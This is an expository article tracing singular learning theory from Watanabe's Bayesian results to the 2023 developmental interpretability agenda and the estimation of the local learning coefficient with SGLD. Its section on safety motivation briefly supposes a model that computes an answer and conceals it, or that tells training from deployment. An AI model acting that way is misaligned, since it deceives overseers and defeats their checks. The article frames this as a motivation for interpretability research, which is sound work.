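# From singular learning theory to developmental interpretability: how a theory of Bayesian learning became an experimental program

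## The theory before the experiments: Bayesian learning in singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are the best-known case. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory using algebraic geometry. He announced the main theorem in a 1999 conference paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, and followed it with a 2001 journal article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*. Later authors refer to his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, for the proofs.

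Deep learning researchers made little use of this work for two decades. In 2020 Murfet, Wei and colleagues, a group of mathematicians and statisticians at the University of Melbourne, tried to change that with *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, which argued that the standard statistical tools fail on neural networks for reasons that Watanabe's theory explains. From 2023 some of them worked with AI safety researchers to adapt the theory's central quantity to track how networks change during training. They called the resulting program developmental interpretability.

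### Two kinds of learning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which form a list w of length d. The loss measures how badly the network predicts at a given w. On a single example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Squared error is a special case, under Gaussian noise. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the expected loss over the true data distribution. Nobody can compute L exactly for real data, but the theorems concern its geometry.

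Practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A program picks a small random batch of examples, moves the parameters w a short step in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest, and repeats. The result is a single setting of the parameters.

Bayesian learning yields a probability distribution over all settings of the parameters w. It starts from a prior φ(w), the distribution before any data, and uses Bayes's rule to update it to a posterior proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n examples. Because of the exponential, small differences in loss can have large effects. If two parameters have the same prior density but one has an average loss 0.02 lower, then after 1,000 examples its posterior density is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as high. Computing the full posterior of a large network is infeasible, but mathematicians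 can prove theorems about it.

### Regular and singular models

Textbook results about the posterior assume that different parameters give different distributions and that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The entries of this matrix are the average products of the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to each pair of parameters. It is positive definite when every small move in parameter space changes the distribution to first order. A model that meets both conditions is called regular, and one that breaks either is called singular. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows to a Gaussian around a single best parameter.

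A network with one hidden unit already violates the regularity conditions. Suppose it computes f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling b and halving a leaves the output unchanged for every x. When b is positive, only the product ab matters, so every point on that part of the curve ab = 1 gives the same function. Murfet and colleagues proved more generally that each hidden unit of a feedforward ReLU network allows a rescaling of this kind, which makes the Fisher matrix degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

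Rescaling alone would be easy to handle, since one could keep the product ab as the only parameter. The difficulty comes when the number of free directions differs from place to place. Suppose the correct output is always zero. The perfect parameters are then those with ab = 0, which form a cross made of the two axes. On each arm, away from the centre, only one of the two parameters can change while the output stays at zero. At the centre, either a or b can change, but not both at once. Geometers call such a crossing point a singularity.

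In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan described this situation in terms of symmetries. Murfet agreed with most of the description but thought the word "symmetry" insufficient. He spoke of degeneracy, meaning the ways parameters can vary without changing what the network computes. The rescalings come with the architecture and exist nearly everywhere, but the interesting degeneracy differs between solutions because they use the parameters differently.

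### Counting the parameters with low loss

The theory measures degeneracy by volume. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced this local definition in *The Local Learning Coefficient*; Watanabe's original coefficient uses the whole parameter space and a global minimum. In algebraic geometry, this number is called the real log canonical threshold. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so the minimum is more degenerate. Each time an already small tolerance is halved, it takes about λ more bits to specify the set of acceptable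 parameters.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two losses in two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. Suppose both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂². If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), that bound is greater than 1, so every w₁ is allowed. Beyond that, the range of allowed w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the disc shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its area, while the region around the axes shrinks to about a tenth.

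The single hidden unit with target zero falls in between. If the inputs are symmetric about zero, its loss is proportional to a²b², and the same integration gives an area that behaves like 2·ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε). So λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2. The extra logarithm comes from the crossing of the two arms.

Most losses are harder to integrate. For these, Watanabe uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates that makes the loss locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change of coordinates also stretches volume, by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂) and so on. The coefficient is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is already a product, with no stretching, so its coefficient is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns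 the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) with a stretching factor of |u₁|, so the coefficient is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

When the loss is locally a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, so no such machinery is needed. A regular model with d parameters has d squares, which gives λ = d/2. Murfet's example in the interview has ten parameters but only eight squares, so two directions leave the loss unchanged and λ = 4. This is why people describe 2λ as an effective number of parameters, though in general it need not be a whole number.

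In a singular model, λ also depends on the data distribution. Murfet and colleagues tried to show this with a 21-parameter ReLU network and three targets of increasing complexity. A regular model of that size would have λ = 10.5; their estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. The estimates rise with complexity, as predicted, but each increase is smaller than most of the reported standard deviations (roughly 0.02 to 0.03), and they had no exact values to compare them with. Exact calculation is laborious and covers only a few families of models, so the arrival in 2023 of a sampling method that scaled to large networks was very important.

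### What the Hessian misses

Long before this work, researchers had tried to measure how "flat" a minimum is. The usual tool is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in each direction. This is reasonable in a regular model, because the volume of parameter space with loss within ε of the minimum is approximately c·ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters and the curvature determines the constant c.

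At a degenerate minimum, the Hessian does not determine the coefficient λ, because second derivatives cannot distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one. For example, the losses w₁² + w₂⁴ and w₁² have the same Hessian at the origin, with curvature 2 along w₁ and 0 along w₂. But w₂ has no effect on the second loss, while in the first the w₂⁴ term confines w₂ to a width of order ε^(1/4). This adds 1/4 to the coefficient, so λ is 3/4 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second.

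Curvature can also differ between parameters that give the same function. The single hidden unit from the earlier example, with loss (ab − 1)², computes the same function at a = 1, b = 1 as at a = 10, b = 0.1, but the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unaffected by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss.

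### The free energy formula

The volume exponent matters for learning because the posterior mass of a region depends on how many good parameters the region contains as well as on how good the best one is. The quantity that combines the two is the free energy,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

the negative logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant. Statisticians use it to compare models, and prefer the model with the lower value.

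A rough argument shows where λ enters. After n examples, the parameters that still carry appreciable weight are those whose loss lies within about 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law they occupy a volume proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Take the negative logarithm, add the cost of the minimum loss itself, and the result is Watanabe's formula:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms of constant order,

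where w₀ is an optimal parameter. The first term measures fit and the second complexity. The proof is much harder than this sketch, because Lₙ fluctuates around L and the fluctuations have to stay under control near the singularities.

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models with a penalty of (d/2) log n. For neural networks, this penalty is absurdly large. With a million parameters and a million examples, it is about 6.9 per example, as large as the entire loss of a classifier that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes. Murfet and colleagues point out that under the BIC one should almost never choose a deep network, and they trace this conclusion to a mathematical error. The BIC comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian and uses the logarithm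 of the determinant of the Hessian. At a degenerate minimum the determinant is zero, so the logarithm is undefined. The correct penalty is λ log n, and λ can be far below d/2.

When the model can represent the truth exactly, the same coefficient also determines the average error of the Bayesian prediction to leading order. Beyond the unavoidable randomness in the data, this error is λ/n, which is the rate at which λ log n grows with n.

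### What the formula assumes

The formula holds in the limit where n goes to infinity while the network, and hence d, stays fixed. Watanabe (2024) concedes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that in deep learning even a huge sample is far from infinite relative to the network. The theorem also requires independent examples, a bounded parameter space and an analytic loss, meaning one that equals its power series near each point. ReLU networks can violate the last requirement because ReLU has a kink at zero. Murfet and colleagues obtained similar estimates with a smooth substitute for ReLU and concluded that the kink is probably not a fundamental problem.

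A further, more substantive condition is relative finite variance, which requires all optimal parameters to give the same distribution. It also requires that, near the optimum, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio (the gap in log-probability between an optimal parameter and a nearby one) be at most a constant multiple of its mean. Both requirements hold automatically when some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly.

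A coin shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model permits only a probability of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are then equally close to the truth but give different distributions. The surplus of heads over tails determines which one fits a particular sample better, and this surplus is typically of order √n, much larger than a term of order log n for large n. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data, and researchers disputed in 2025 and 2026 whether the assumptions hold for trained networks.

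### Competition between regions

The formula also applies to parts of the parameter space. If the space is divided into regions, each region has its own lowest loss and its own coefficient. A region's posterior mass is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call this internal model selection in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, because the criterion statisticians use to choose between models here applies to regions of a single model.

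The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n, so loss matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate. For example, if region A has loss 0.10 and λ = 5, and region B has loss 0.08 and λ = 8, their free energies are 0.10n + 5 log n and 0.08n + 8 log n, ignoring constant terms and using natural logarithms.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
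|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.1 | 89.7 | about 5,700 to 1 for A |
| 900 | 124.0 | 126.4 | about 11 to 1 for A |
| 1,040 | 138.7 | 138.8 | about even |
| 1,200 | 155.5 | 152.7 | about 15 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 238.0 | 220.8 | about 30 million to 1 for B |

The two are equal when 0.02n = 3 log n, or n/log n = 150, which gives n of about 1,040. Such a jump of the posterior from one region to another is a Bayesian phase transition, and the n at which it occurs is the critical sample size. At n = 1,000, if the prior density is the same at both points, the best parameter in B has a posterior density about 485 million times that of the best parameter in A. Region A still holds about twice as much of the posterior as B, because it contains many more parameters that are nearly as good as its best.

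Such transitions move the posterior from a region with higher loss and lower λ to one with lower loss and higher λ. If one region had both lower loss and lower λ, it would hold more of the posterior at every sample size, and no transition would occur. Watanabe notes in his 2024 review that the region with the lowest free energy, which holds the most posterior mass, can differ from the one with the lowest generalisation error.

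The constants that the example leaves out can change the critical sample size. If B's constant is larger by 3, the critical sample size rises from about 1,040 to about 1,215. When n is small, such terms can determine whether a transition happens at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a tension in using a formula that holds for infinite n to compare regions at finite n. Experiments have to test whether the approximation is good enough in a given system.

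This theory describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows. In neural network training, SGD instead moves a single point step by step, usually over a fixed data set, and no theorem shows that the posterior's phase transitions also occur there. In Filan's interview, Murfet said he expected the two processes to resemble each other, but that this was a prediction to test empirically and had no rigorous justification yet.

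## 2023: the proposal to interpret networks through their development

Singular learning theory reached AI safety researchers in 2023, largely through teaching material and one conference. On 16 June Liam Carroll, an independent AI safety researcher, began *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of posts explaining Watanabe's results on LessWrong, a web forum where many researchers publish work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Three days later a summit on the theory and its use for alignment opened in Berkeley. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced a week of streamed tutorials followed by a week of research talks. Lin thought major progress on alignment would probably require a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems build up knowledge, but did not expect that understanding to solve alignment by itself.

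The meeting led to a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel published with Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden on 12 July 2023. It proposed studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

### Following the network as it forms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network computes its outputs. They usually study a fully trained network, looking for features (properties of the input that the network represents) and circuits (groups of weights that carry out a particular computation). Hoogland and colleagues proposed following the network through training instead and interpreting each new piece of structure as it appeared. They called this developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains an adult organism through the main steps of its growth from an embryo.

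The proposal's basic idea was not new, as its proponents acknowledged. In a post called *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra had already urged researchers to repeat their analyses on checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. Asked about the overlap, Hoogland said the main difference was the proposal's emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory describes them.

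The proposal's main examples were two findings that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. The first concerned induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or part of a word) and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. These heads form during a fairly short period of training, when the model also improves sharply at in-context learning, the use of earlier tokens to predict later ones. The second finding was that a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, learns to store more features than it has dimensions.

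### Why phase transitions

Hoogland and colleagues began their case for phase transitions by observing that such changes exist. Besides the two examples from Anthropic, they cited work on how the game-playing system AlphaZero acquires chess knowledge and on stepwise learning in networks trained without labels.

They also expected phase transitions to be easy to find, because in physics some measurable quantities diverge at a transition and large-scale order appears. The learning coefficient might be such a quantity in neural networks, and circuits might be the large-scale order. They admitted they did not yet know how to construct finer measures, or what mathematical form the order takes.

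The last argument for the proposal was that transitions might be universal. Individual mice differ, but their organs fit together in the same way, and without this regularity there could be no science of biology. Interpretability similarly needs different networks to develop similar internal structures. Physicists already know that very different materials can behave alike near a transition, and they group such materials into universality classes.

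These last two arguments draw on the physics of second-order transitions, which are continuous, as when a heated magnet gradually loses its magnetism. The free energy formula instead describes a jump between separate regions of parameter space, which Murfet later classed as a first-order transition, like the boiling of water. A jump may be just as easy to spot, but universality classes belong to continuous transitions, so that part of the analogy needs a separate argument.

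### The conjecture

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged a gap between the posterior's phase transitions and the sudden changes seen in SGD training. They wrote that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in an individual particle, which is what an SGD run resembles. They nevertheless conjectured that most of the changes that the deep learning literature calls phase transitions over training time "are genuine phase transitions in the sense of SLT".

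They reasoned that both kinds of change have a common cause in the geometry of the loss. This makes some relationship likely, but the conjecture is a much stronger claim. SGD depends on the slope of the loss along its own path, while the posterior depends on whole volumes of parameter space, including places that SGD never visits. Their only direct evidence came from the small autoencoder, where they reported checking the relationship by hand. Testing it more widely was one of their immediate priorities.

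They also adopted the working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions for researchers to organise interpretation around them. Either this hypothesis or the conjecture could be false while the other was true. If sudden changes were common but unrelated to the posterior, researchers could still examine the checkpoints around them, but would have no particular reason to use the learning coefficient to find them. If the changes were phase transitions in the theory's sense but rare, the theory would be right but of little help to interpretability.

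### What it was meant to do for safety

Many proposals for aligning advanced AI depend on understanding what happens inside a network. Developers want to know, for example, whether a model computes an answer and then conceals it, or whether it can tell training from deployment. Testing inputs and outputs is generally not enough to settle these questions.

Hoogland and colleagues' modest goal was to detect when structure changes during training, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and work out how it relates to existing structures. People who evaluate or interpret models would then know when and where to look, so safety work would take less effort. Ideally, developers could intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or stop the training run.

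They also had a more speculative goal, which they explained using the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic. In one simple model of computation, a program is in effect a transcript of how it was built from basic parts by fixed rules. They hoped to understand a trained network partly as a transcript of its phase transitions, with the more specific knowledge it had learned from the data filling in the content.

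John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that Hoogland and colleagues had understated their case. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so an observer has plenty of warning and can extrapolate, but that extrapolation fails at a transition. He concluded that the transitions matter most for safety.

Prevention requires warning before the change is complete, but it was unclear whether the new measures would give any. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could recognise a transition in advance. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that in the group's limited experience, including with the small autoencoder, the learning coefficient seemed to register them earlier. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

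### How it could fail, and the plan to find out

Hoogland and colleagues listed four simple ways in which the program might fail:

- Transitions are too infrequent. Large structures such as induction heads form in them, but the network acquires almost everything else gradually.
- Transitions are too frequent. Some part of the network is always going through one, and researchers have no good way to choose which to study.
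- Transitions are too large. Many involve most of the network and cannot be broken down, so each one means interpreting the whole network again.
- Transitions are too isolated. Important structures form in them, but researchers cannot combine the separate accounts into a quantitative understanding of the final network.

They offered evidence only against the possibility that transitions are too large. Networks can perform very well even when experimenters restrict learning to a few directions in parameter space, and classifiers with k categories tend to learn within a slowly changing space of k dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single direction can involve every weight in the network. Their other example, pruning, is better evidence, because researchers can often delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

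The plan had two phases, and the first would be six months of "sanity checks". The group would complete its analyses of the small autoencoder and induction heads, then build a library of further examples from areas such as vision and code. For these it would choose networks already known to contain identifiable structure by the end of training, so that it could check its results against that structure.

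Each analysis in the library was to follow the same steps. Researchers would look for transitions using the training and test losses, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from Watanabe's theory that reflects how much predictions vary across the posterior. They would save checkpoints at the transitions and try to sort the weights into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones. In catastrophe theory, a gradual change in the control variables can make the state variables jump; the proposal cited the theory's founder, René Thom, as an influence. Researchers would then apply mechanistic interpretability to the checkpoints and compare the results with the structure of the finished network. In the second phase, they would develop better theoretical and experimental tools.

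All of this required a way to measure the learning coefficient, and Lau and colleagues released their estimator the following month.

### Timaeus

In October, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) announced Timaeus, a new AI safety research organisation that would pursue the agenda. They had been planning it since June. Hoogland became executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel took charge of strategy and outreach. They credited Murfet, of the University of Melbourne, with establishing the agenda.

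Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. It was announced the same autumn as a retreat in Amsterdam in September, a hackathon in Melbourne in October and a conference in Oxford in November. The founders wanted to draw established mathematicians and scientists into alignment because they thought a shortage of senior researchers was holding the field back. They acknowledged that both the research and the outreach could also speed up the development of more capable AI. When asked about this, the group said that it did not publish by default and decided project by project whether to do so.

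Phase transitions do occur in neural network training, but nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment work. The founders called this the strongest criticism they knew of. They considered the program a good investment if many important structures form in transitions, and said that finding out whether they do was a top priority.

One commenter suspected that a detector of transitions would be "firing all the time". A member of the group replied that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. Large ones, such as the onset of in-context learning, would be easiest to find because they change how the whole network computes, and small ones would require better instruments. The member added that the program could also fail if there were a gap in size below the few large transitions, and everything relevant to alignment happened at scales too small to study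 without enormous amounts of computation or much more sophisticated ideas.

### What counts as a phase transition

Another commenter on the announcement questioned whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toy models. Many such networks have S-shaped loss curves, in which the loss stays nearly level, drops quickly and levels off again. But the commenter knew of no case that was clearly a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and thought that the formation of induction heads probably had nothing to do with a change in the minimum of some energy. A simpler explanation was that when a behaviour needs several components to work together, improving one does little good until the others are partly in place.

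The single hidden unit with loss (ab − 1)² shows how this works. Suppose a and b both start at 0.01, and training follows the gradient in very small steps. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so both change slowly at first. The product p = ab obeys dp/dt = 4p(1 − p), the equation for logistic growth. The loss takes about 1.75 units of time to fall from nearly 1 to 0.81, and only another 1.1 to fall to 0.01. This calculation produces the familiar plateau and sharp drop without using a posterior.

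Murfet replied by distinguishing Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps, from dynamical transitions. In a dynamical transition, one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) replaces another as the one that dominates the path of SGD. In the clearest cases, the loss plateaus near each of the two points. He agreed that the link between the two kinds of transition is not obvious, but thought that the theory supplies one, because critical points of the loss also dominate the phases of the posterior.

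Researchers can test the conjecture in particular cases. Suppose training moves from near one critical point to near another with lower loss. Murfet argued that the main requirement for a matching Bayesian transition to exist is a higher LLC at the second point. Researchers can therefore estimate the LLC at both points and treat a rise as evidence that a Bayesian transition underlies the dynamical one.

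A rise would suggest only that the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. That sample size could be far from the number of examples in the actual training set, and something else might have caused SGD's move. Murfet said one could be "reasonably confident" that Bayesian transitions exist in networks beyond toy models, but he did not claim that anyone had established this. The commenter asked people who write "phase transition" to state whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

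In February 2024, Timaeus's first progress update reported transitions in two small transformers that were consistent with the Bayesian kind but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The group therefore began to call them developmental stages, a term borrowed from biology. It still did not expect all structure to form in such stages, but now thought that enough of the important structure did. The change addressed part of the complaint about terminology but somewhat weakened Wentworth's argument, which depended on transitions being sudden.

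### A reviewer's reservations

Around the end of 2024, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post by Hoogland and colleagues for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. She considered the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, because it tried to understand deep learning directly and had a powerful mathematical tool for doing so. But she was not convinced that it should centre on phase transitions. She thought it should centre on generalisation, the performance of a network on data outside its training set, which the theory might help to explain whether or not transitions are common. She thought generalisation mattered more for alignment because safety training has to carry over to new situations. Whether the theory explains generalisation was already disputed in 2023.

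Kosoy also found two pieces missing from the theory. One was the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD. She suggested extending the theory to SGD or to another practical algorithm, such as a sampler that converges to the posterior if it runs long enough. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the sampler must run, much as the learning coefficient determines how many examples a Bayesian learner needs.

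The other missing piece was an explanation of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. Watanabe's theorems cover a vast range of models, most of them not worth training, and don't explain why transformers in particular work so well. Kosoy speculated that the explanation might be some universality property, or a connection between the learning coefficients of specific architectures and other measures of simplicity. She wrote that if researchers found both pieces, singular learning theory would become the theory for understanding deep learning, and perhaps learning in general.

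## 2023: making the learning coefficient measurable

The research agenda of July 2023 depended on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which nobody could compute for a network of useful size. In August, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, proposed estimating it with a sampler that explores parameters near those of a trained network and records the average increase in loss. If many nearby parameters have low loss, the sampler finds them easily and the average increase is small, so a small increase points to a degenerate minimum.

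Lau and colleagues released a longer version in September 2024 as *The Local Learning Coefficient*, with two more authors and new experiments. It appeared in the 2025 proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. Their derivation starts from Watanabe's free energy formula and makes four substitutions, each with a drawback.

### From the whole space to one neighbourhood

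Watanabe's formula describes the free energy of the whole parameter space, and its coefficient belongs to the most degenerate of the global minima. Training leaves a network near one particular point w*, which is often not a global minimum at all. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the integral to a small ball B around w* and apply the formula to the ball's free energy Fₙ(B), with the LLC λ(w*) as the coefficient. This requires w* to have the lowest population loss in the ball, and no equally good point in the ball to be more degenerate. The ball must also satisfy relative finite variance. Dropping the log log n and constant-order terms and solving for the coefficient gives

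λ(w*) ≈ (Fₙ(B) − nLₙ(w*)) / log n.

The result describes only one neighbourhood of the landscape. In practice, users don't know the true minimum w*, so they substitute the parameters that training produced. This approximation is reasonable at the end of a successful run but harder to justify at a checkpoint from the middle of training, where the network may not be near any minimum.

### From a hard ball to a Gaussian pull

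Lau and colleagues multiply the posterior density by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), which pulls the sampler back towards w* with a user-chosen strength γ. The sampler needs some restraint because the loss does not limit movement along a flat direction. With the pull, its position along that direction has a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or 0.1 when γ is 100. Confining the sampler to a ball instead would require a rule for handling the boundary.

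A fixed Gaussian factor is positive at w*, so it should change only the constant-order terms of the free energy. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the substitution preserves the LLC, but do not prove it. One difficulty is that, unlike a hard boundary, the Gaussian's pull toward w* can be outweighed by a lower loss elsewhere. With γ = 1, the Gaussian lowers the exponent by 4.5 at a point 3 units away from w*. If the loss there is lower by 0.01 and n is 60,000, the nLₙ term raises the exponent by 600. In such a landscape, the sampler stays near w* partly because it starts there and does not run for long.

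### From the free energy to an average loss

The free energy is the logarithm of an integral. A sampler can be used to estimate averages, but not this integral directly. The inverse temperature β links the integral to the averages. It multiplies the loss term in the posterior, giving a density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) times the prior. At β = 0 the data have no influence, and at β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior.

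The derivative of the free energy with respect to β is the average of nLₙ(w) at that β. The free energy is zero at β = 0, so Fₙ is the mean of these averages over all β from 0 to 1. Computing it this way requires sampling at many temperatures. In 2013 Watanabe showed that a single temperature, β = 1/log n, is enough to approximate Fₙ to leading order. The average of nLₙ(w) at that temperature is nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n plus smaller terms, where w₀ is an optimal parameter. He called this average the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

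Putting a local version of the WBIC in place of the free energy gives the estimator:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here E is the average over the density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). For 60,000 examples, β is about 0.091 and the multiplier nβ is about 5,450.

### Checking the formula by hand

Suppose the network has a single parameter w, the loss is w², and there is no pull toward the trained value of w. The density is proportional to exp(−nβw²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct learning coefficient.

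For the loss w⁴, integration by parts gives ∫exp(−nβw⁴)dw = 4nβ∫w⁴exp(−nβw⁴)dw. The average of w⁴ is then 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4, which is again correct. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the estimates add. The estimate is therefore 3/4 for w₁² + w₂⁴ and 1/2 for w₁² alone, so it differs between two losses that have the same Hessian.

The pull lowers these numbers. For w², the density becomes exp(−(nβ + γ/2)w²), with variance 1/(2nβ + γ), and the estimate becomes

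nβ / (2nβ + γ).

When γ equals nβ, this is 1/3 instead of 1/2. When γ is 100 and nβ is 5,450, it is 0.495, which is close enough for most purposes. But the same pull reduces the estimate for w⁴ from 0.25 to about 0.16, because the loss is so flat near zero that the pull provides much of the confinement. The pull therefore distorts the estimate most in the more degenerate directions, which are the ones the LLC is supposed to distinguish.

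Dropping the log log n term also introduces error into the estimate. The loss a²b², with both parameters between −1 and 1, has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2. With nβ = 5,450, no pull and a perfect sampler, the formula gives about 0.41 instead of 0.5. More data would shrink this error very slowly, at a rate of 1/log n.

### From exact sampling to noisy gradient steps

Exact samples from the local posterior of a neural network are out of reach, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. The sampler repeats the update

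w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + η,

where L_batch is the average loss on a random minibatch, ε is the step size, and η is Gaussian noise with variance ε in every coordinate. The gradient term moves w towards lower loss, the γ term moves it back towards w*, and the noise keeps it from settling. Without the noise and the pull, this would be ordinary SGD.

With the full gradient and very small steps, the update eventually samples the required density. SGLD instead takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from minibatches, which adds noise. Standard samplers correct the error from finite step size with an acceptance test, which sometimes rejects a proposed step. SGLD omits this test because it is inefficient or ineffective with minibatches.

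Lau and colleagues tested how these shortcuts affect the estimates on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They compared SGLD on minibatches of 32 examples with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses all the data at every step and includes the acceptance test. The two gave similar estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. This supports the shortcuts in a small network, where MALA is practical to run, but no theorem covers large networks. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of such samplers, reports that they extract information about the local posterior in degenerate landscapes but offers no theoretical explanation for this.

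SGLD also depends on the choice of coordinates, although the LLC does not. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights in ways that leave its function unchanged can make the sampler unstable unless it takes tiny steps. Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and obtained the same estimate each time, but only after setting a separate step size for each layer by hand. In practice an algorithm would have to learn these step sizes.

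### The procedure

An LLC estimate for one network takes six steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint w* and compute its loss Lₙ(w*) on the training data.
2. Start several independent chains of SGLD at w*, and record the minibatch loss at each step.
3. Discard the burn-in, the early part of each chain in which the loss is still climbing.
4. Average the remaining losses over all steps and chains.
5. Subtract the starting loss Lₙ(w*).
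6. Multiply by nβ.

To follow a network through training, researchers repeat this estimate at each saved checkpoint. Small errors in the losses being subtracted matter because the difference is multiplied by nβ, which is large. With nβ at 5,450, an error of 0.01 in the starting loss shifts the estimate by about 55.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting. Its effect is easy to calculate for the loss w² with full gradients and no pull toward the starting point. The table gives the expected estimate from the 400th step of a chain that starts at the minimum, with nβ = 5,450. The correct value is 0.5.

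| Step size ε | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 0.0003 | 2.75 |
| 0.0004 | grows without limit |

If the steps are too small, the chain has not spread out by the time it ends, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, each step overshoots the minimum, and the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. The estimate barely changes over a range of step sizes in between. A real network has both steep and shallow directions. The steepest ones limit the step size, so the chain needs many steps to spread out along the shallow ones. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on linear networks, the step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a hundred million, while the chains grew from 10,000 steps to 50,000.

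Users look for such a plateau by repeating the estimate with different settings. Timaeus' *devinterp* package has a tool that does this for every combination of step size and inverse temperature, by default with eight values of each, and plots the results.

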